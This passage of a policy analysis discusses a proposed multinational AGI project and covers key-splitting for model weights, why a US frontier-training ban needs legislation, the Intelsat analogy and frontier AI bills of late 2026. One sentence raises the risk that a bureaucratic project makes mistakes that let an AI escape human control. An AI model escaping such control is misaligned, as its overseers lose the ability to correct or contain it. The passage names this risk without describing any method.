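The United States can veto any vote, but six of its eight partners could decrypt the weights without it. Congress would probably insist that decryption require the American part of the key, which would also let the United States block everyone else from decrypting them. Splitting the key also protects stored copies better than a model in use, because the computers running the model have to decrypt the weights or process them inside specially protected hardware.

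The Commerce Department has repealed its control on model weights, so it might allow this arrangement for an unclassified civilian model without a license. The partners would want a statute to protect their access if the policy changed. A model built for weapons would need State Department approval or an exemption like the one Congress arranged for Australia and Britain.

### Why the training ban needs legislation

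Members would promise to allow training runs above 10^27 computing operations only if the project gave permission and verified that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The draft treaty is therefore a little looser than the plan's summary, which describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project. The 10^27 limit is ten times the threshold in the repealed American rule on weights.

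No existing federal statute clearly gives the President power to impose such a ban on American companies. Export controls can keep a lab from sending chips or technology to foreigners, but they do not stop it from training a model for its own use on its own computers in the United States. A lab that wins the project's contract can agree to end its other frontier work, but an executive agreement would not by itself create a new legal duty for competitors that have signed no contract.

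An Article II treaty would be of limited help. In theory, the Senate could approve a ban precise enough for courts to apply directly, but the threshold in this draft can change as algorithms improve, and the project would decide on the changes. Under the appeals court ruling on ozone, such later decisions do not automatically become US law. Prosecutors would also need a criminal statute, and inspectors would need legal authority to enter private data centers.

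Congress would therefore have to set the rule, choose penalties and give an American official the power to enforce it. That official could adopt the project's new thresholds after hearing from the affected companies. A statute that let the project itself shut down its competitors would face the constitutional objections to foreign votes and self-interested regulators.

The ban is even more central to an earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), under which a single secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would make cloud-computing companies block training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the 2026 figure. MAGIC would work on safer kinds of AI before making them more capable, and would share the benefits among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest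 a neutral site such as Singapore and set no American voting share, so Congress would have to ban frontier work at home in return for a much less certain role abroad. They expect national bans in the United States and a few other countries to come first, but do not discuss the legislation needed to enforce them.

### How far satellites resemble AGI

Comsat did not need a ban of this kind because the federal government controlled all American launchers in the early 1960s, and a private company could not launch a rival satellite without government help. The government has no equivalent control over AI, because private companies own almost all the specialized chips. Forethought accepts in its 2025 report on Intelsat that this makes an AGI project harder to establish, but it expects governments to become more involved as costs and military interest grow.

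Military use is another difference between Intelsat and an AI venture. The armed forces built their own satellite systems and left Intelsat mostly commercial. The same AI weights can write software, plan an attack or control drones, so military and commercial use would be harder to separate. The 2025 report suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies, and also suggests that AI might one day help monitor how others use a model. Limiting access is more practical, but most members would be paying for technology they could not examine.

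The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in 1964. At that time it needed their agreement on radio frequencies and ground stations, but not their technology. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they could not. Today ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot replace, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. This gives allies a better chance of winning real concessions, although negotiations between more equal partners may take longer than the two years between the Comsat law and the first Intelsat agreements.

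Forethought also argues that much larger profits would make an AGI agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. It estimates that the AI market was already above $600 billion, compared with about $23 billion for satellite communications. But larger profits make sharing more expensive for the United States and give the leading country more reason to break the agreement once it no longer needs help.

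The analogy is most useful for understanding American motives. The United States chose to share the satellite system without much pressure from its partners. It wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it expected a system built by AT&T to serve mainly rich ones. The technology's strategic importance was therefore a reason to share it. A project founded by nine wealthy countries would win less goodwill in developing countries, though the plan offers poorer countries some equity and cheap access to its models.

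### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

No US law has yet created a regulator for frontier AI, so there is no official to enforce the training ban. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three proposals before Congress in early December were more ambitious. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

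| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would control developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |

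The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a shared project would need. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, make companies specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Those inputs include computing power, so the office might be able to impose something like the plan's threshold. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt work almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months to come into force.

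Even this power would not clearly support a monopoly. A regulator could use it to stop a lab whose training was dangerous, but would need different authority to stop a lab with a good safety record on the ground that Congress had reserved frontier training for another entity. The MONITOR Act's approval system fits the plan less well because it applies when a company releases a model, after the training that the plan is meant to prevent.

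A July summary of the earlier FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day, along with emergency orders against developers. A year of fines for one violation would total $365 million, which might not deter a company preparing a trillion-dollar training run, so courts or officials would need the power to stop the run itself.

That July bill also excluded the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan. Similar wording in a later law might benefit a project run entirely by the US government, but probably not an international organization, because it is not part of the federal government.

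A state could impose stricter rules on the project's American data centers unless the law that set up the project prevented it, because none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called her bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have set one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-sponsor.

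Hashim and colleagues mention no role for foreign governments in any of the three bills. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes a smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a response to more than 1,300 AI company employees who asked the United States to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. But the act's main provision directs the Commerce Department's AI center to monitor how far AI systems are developing their successors, rather than to build a project with allies.

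Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

### Why the United States might join

Forethought argues that the plan would let the United States secure its lead in AI while giving up relatively little. Allies would share the cost and supply researchers. Some American researchers might also be more willing to work under strict security rules for an international project than for their own government. Chip suppliers could supply the project first, expand production and refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement. Shared control would also make it harder for one leader to misuse the technology.

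Allies could add pressure by withholding chipmaking equipment, closing their markets to American AI, building a rival project or stopping their citizens from working on US ones. The paper even discusses cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and war. These threats sound implausible today, but a government that expected AGI to leave it powerless might take risks it would now reject.

The argument for pressure is strongest if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The author thinks these leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet. In that case, saving money would be a larger part of the project's appeal, and it would be less likely to happen.

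The supply-chain argument also has a gap, because TSMC is central to it but Taiwan would not be a founder. The United States has already begun coordinating AI supply chains through Pax Silica without giving its partners votes. To join a binding project, it would have to believe that the project would secure considerably more chips, talent or money than those looser arrangements.

The author's support is tentative. The main doubts concern the novelty of the arrangement, slow or poor decisions by a large bureaucracy, and the concentration of power in one project compared with well-regulated private labs. The author also concedes that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it as perhaps the only feasible route to meaningful international control. (A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but could stall in the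 Security Council and might require more concessions to authoritarian governments.)

### A national project or regulated companies

A US-only project could probably move faster, since it would not have to settle disputes among nine governments. Fewer people in fewer countries would also need access to its secrets. The proposal acknowledges both points and adds that a bureaucratic project might fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let an AI escape human control. Accountability might also be clearer in a US-only project. Congress could question the officials in charge and cut their budget, whereas an international organization might have legal immunities, as Intelsat did until its privatization.

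Most of those officials, however, would answer to one President. If the main danger is that a government uses AGI to escape democratic limits, a national project is the riskiest choice. But the shared project would be safer only if its restraints worked. With the United States holding 52 percent of the vote, voting might not restrain anyone in the early years, so most of the restraint would have to come from the founders' agreement, the switches and the split weights.

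Regulated private labs would spread power more widely and leave room for different technical approaches. If one company made a bad decision, its competitors could still choose differently. But the labs would keep racing one another. A single project with a large lead could pause for several months at a dangerous moment, which the author considers one of the main benefits of a monopoly. A regulator with emergency powers could order American labs to pause too, but it could not stop a lab in another country.

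Private development under regulation needs the least new law. Congress would have to create a regulator and give it enough authority, as the three bills attempt to do. The shared project would need a regulator too, because its monopoly depends on stopping everyone else from training. The project would also need money, an agreement with the allies and a law reserving frontier training for it.
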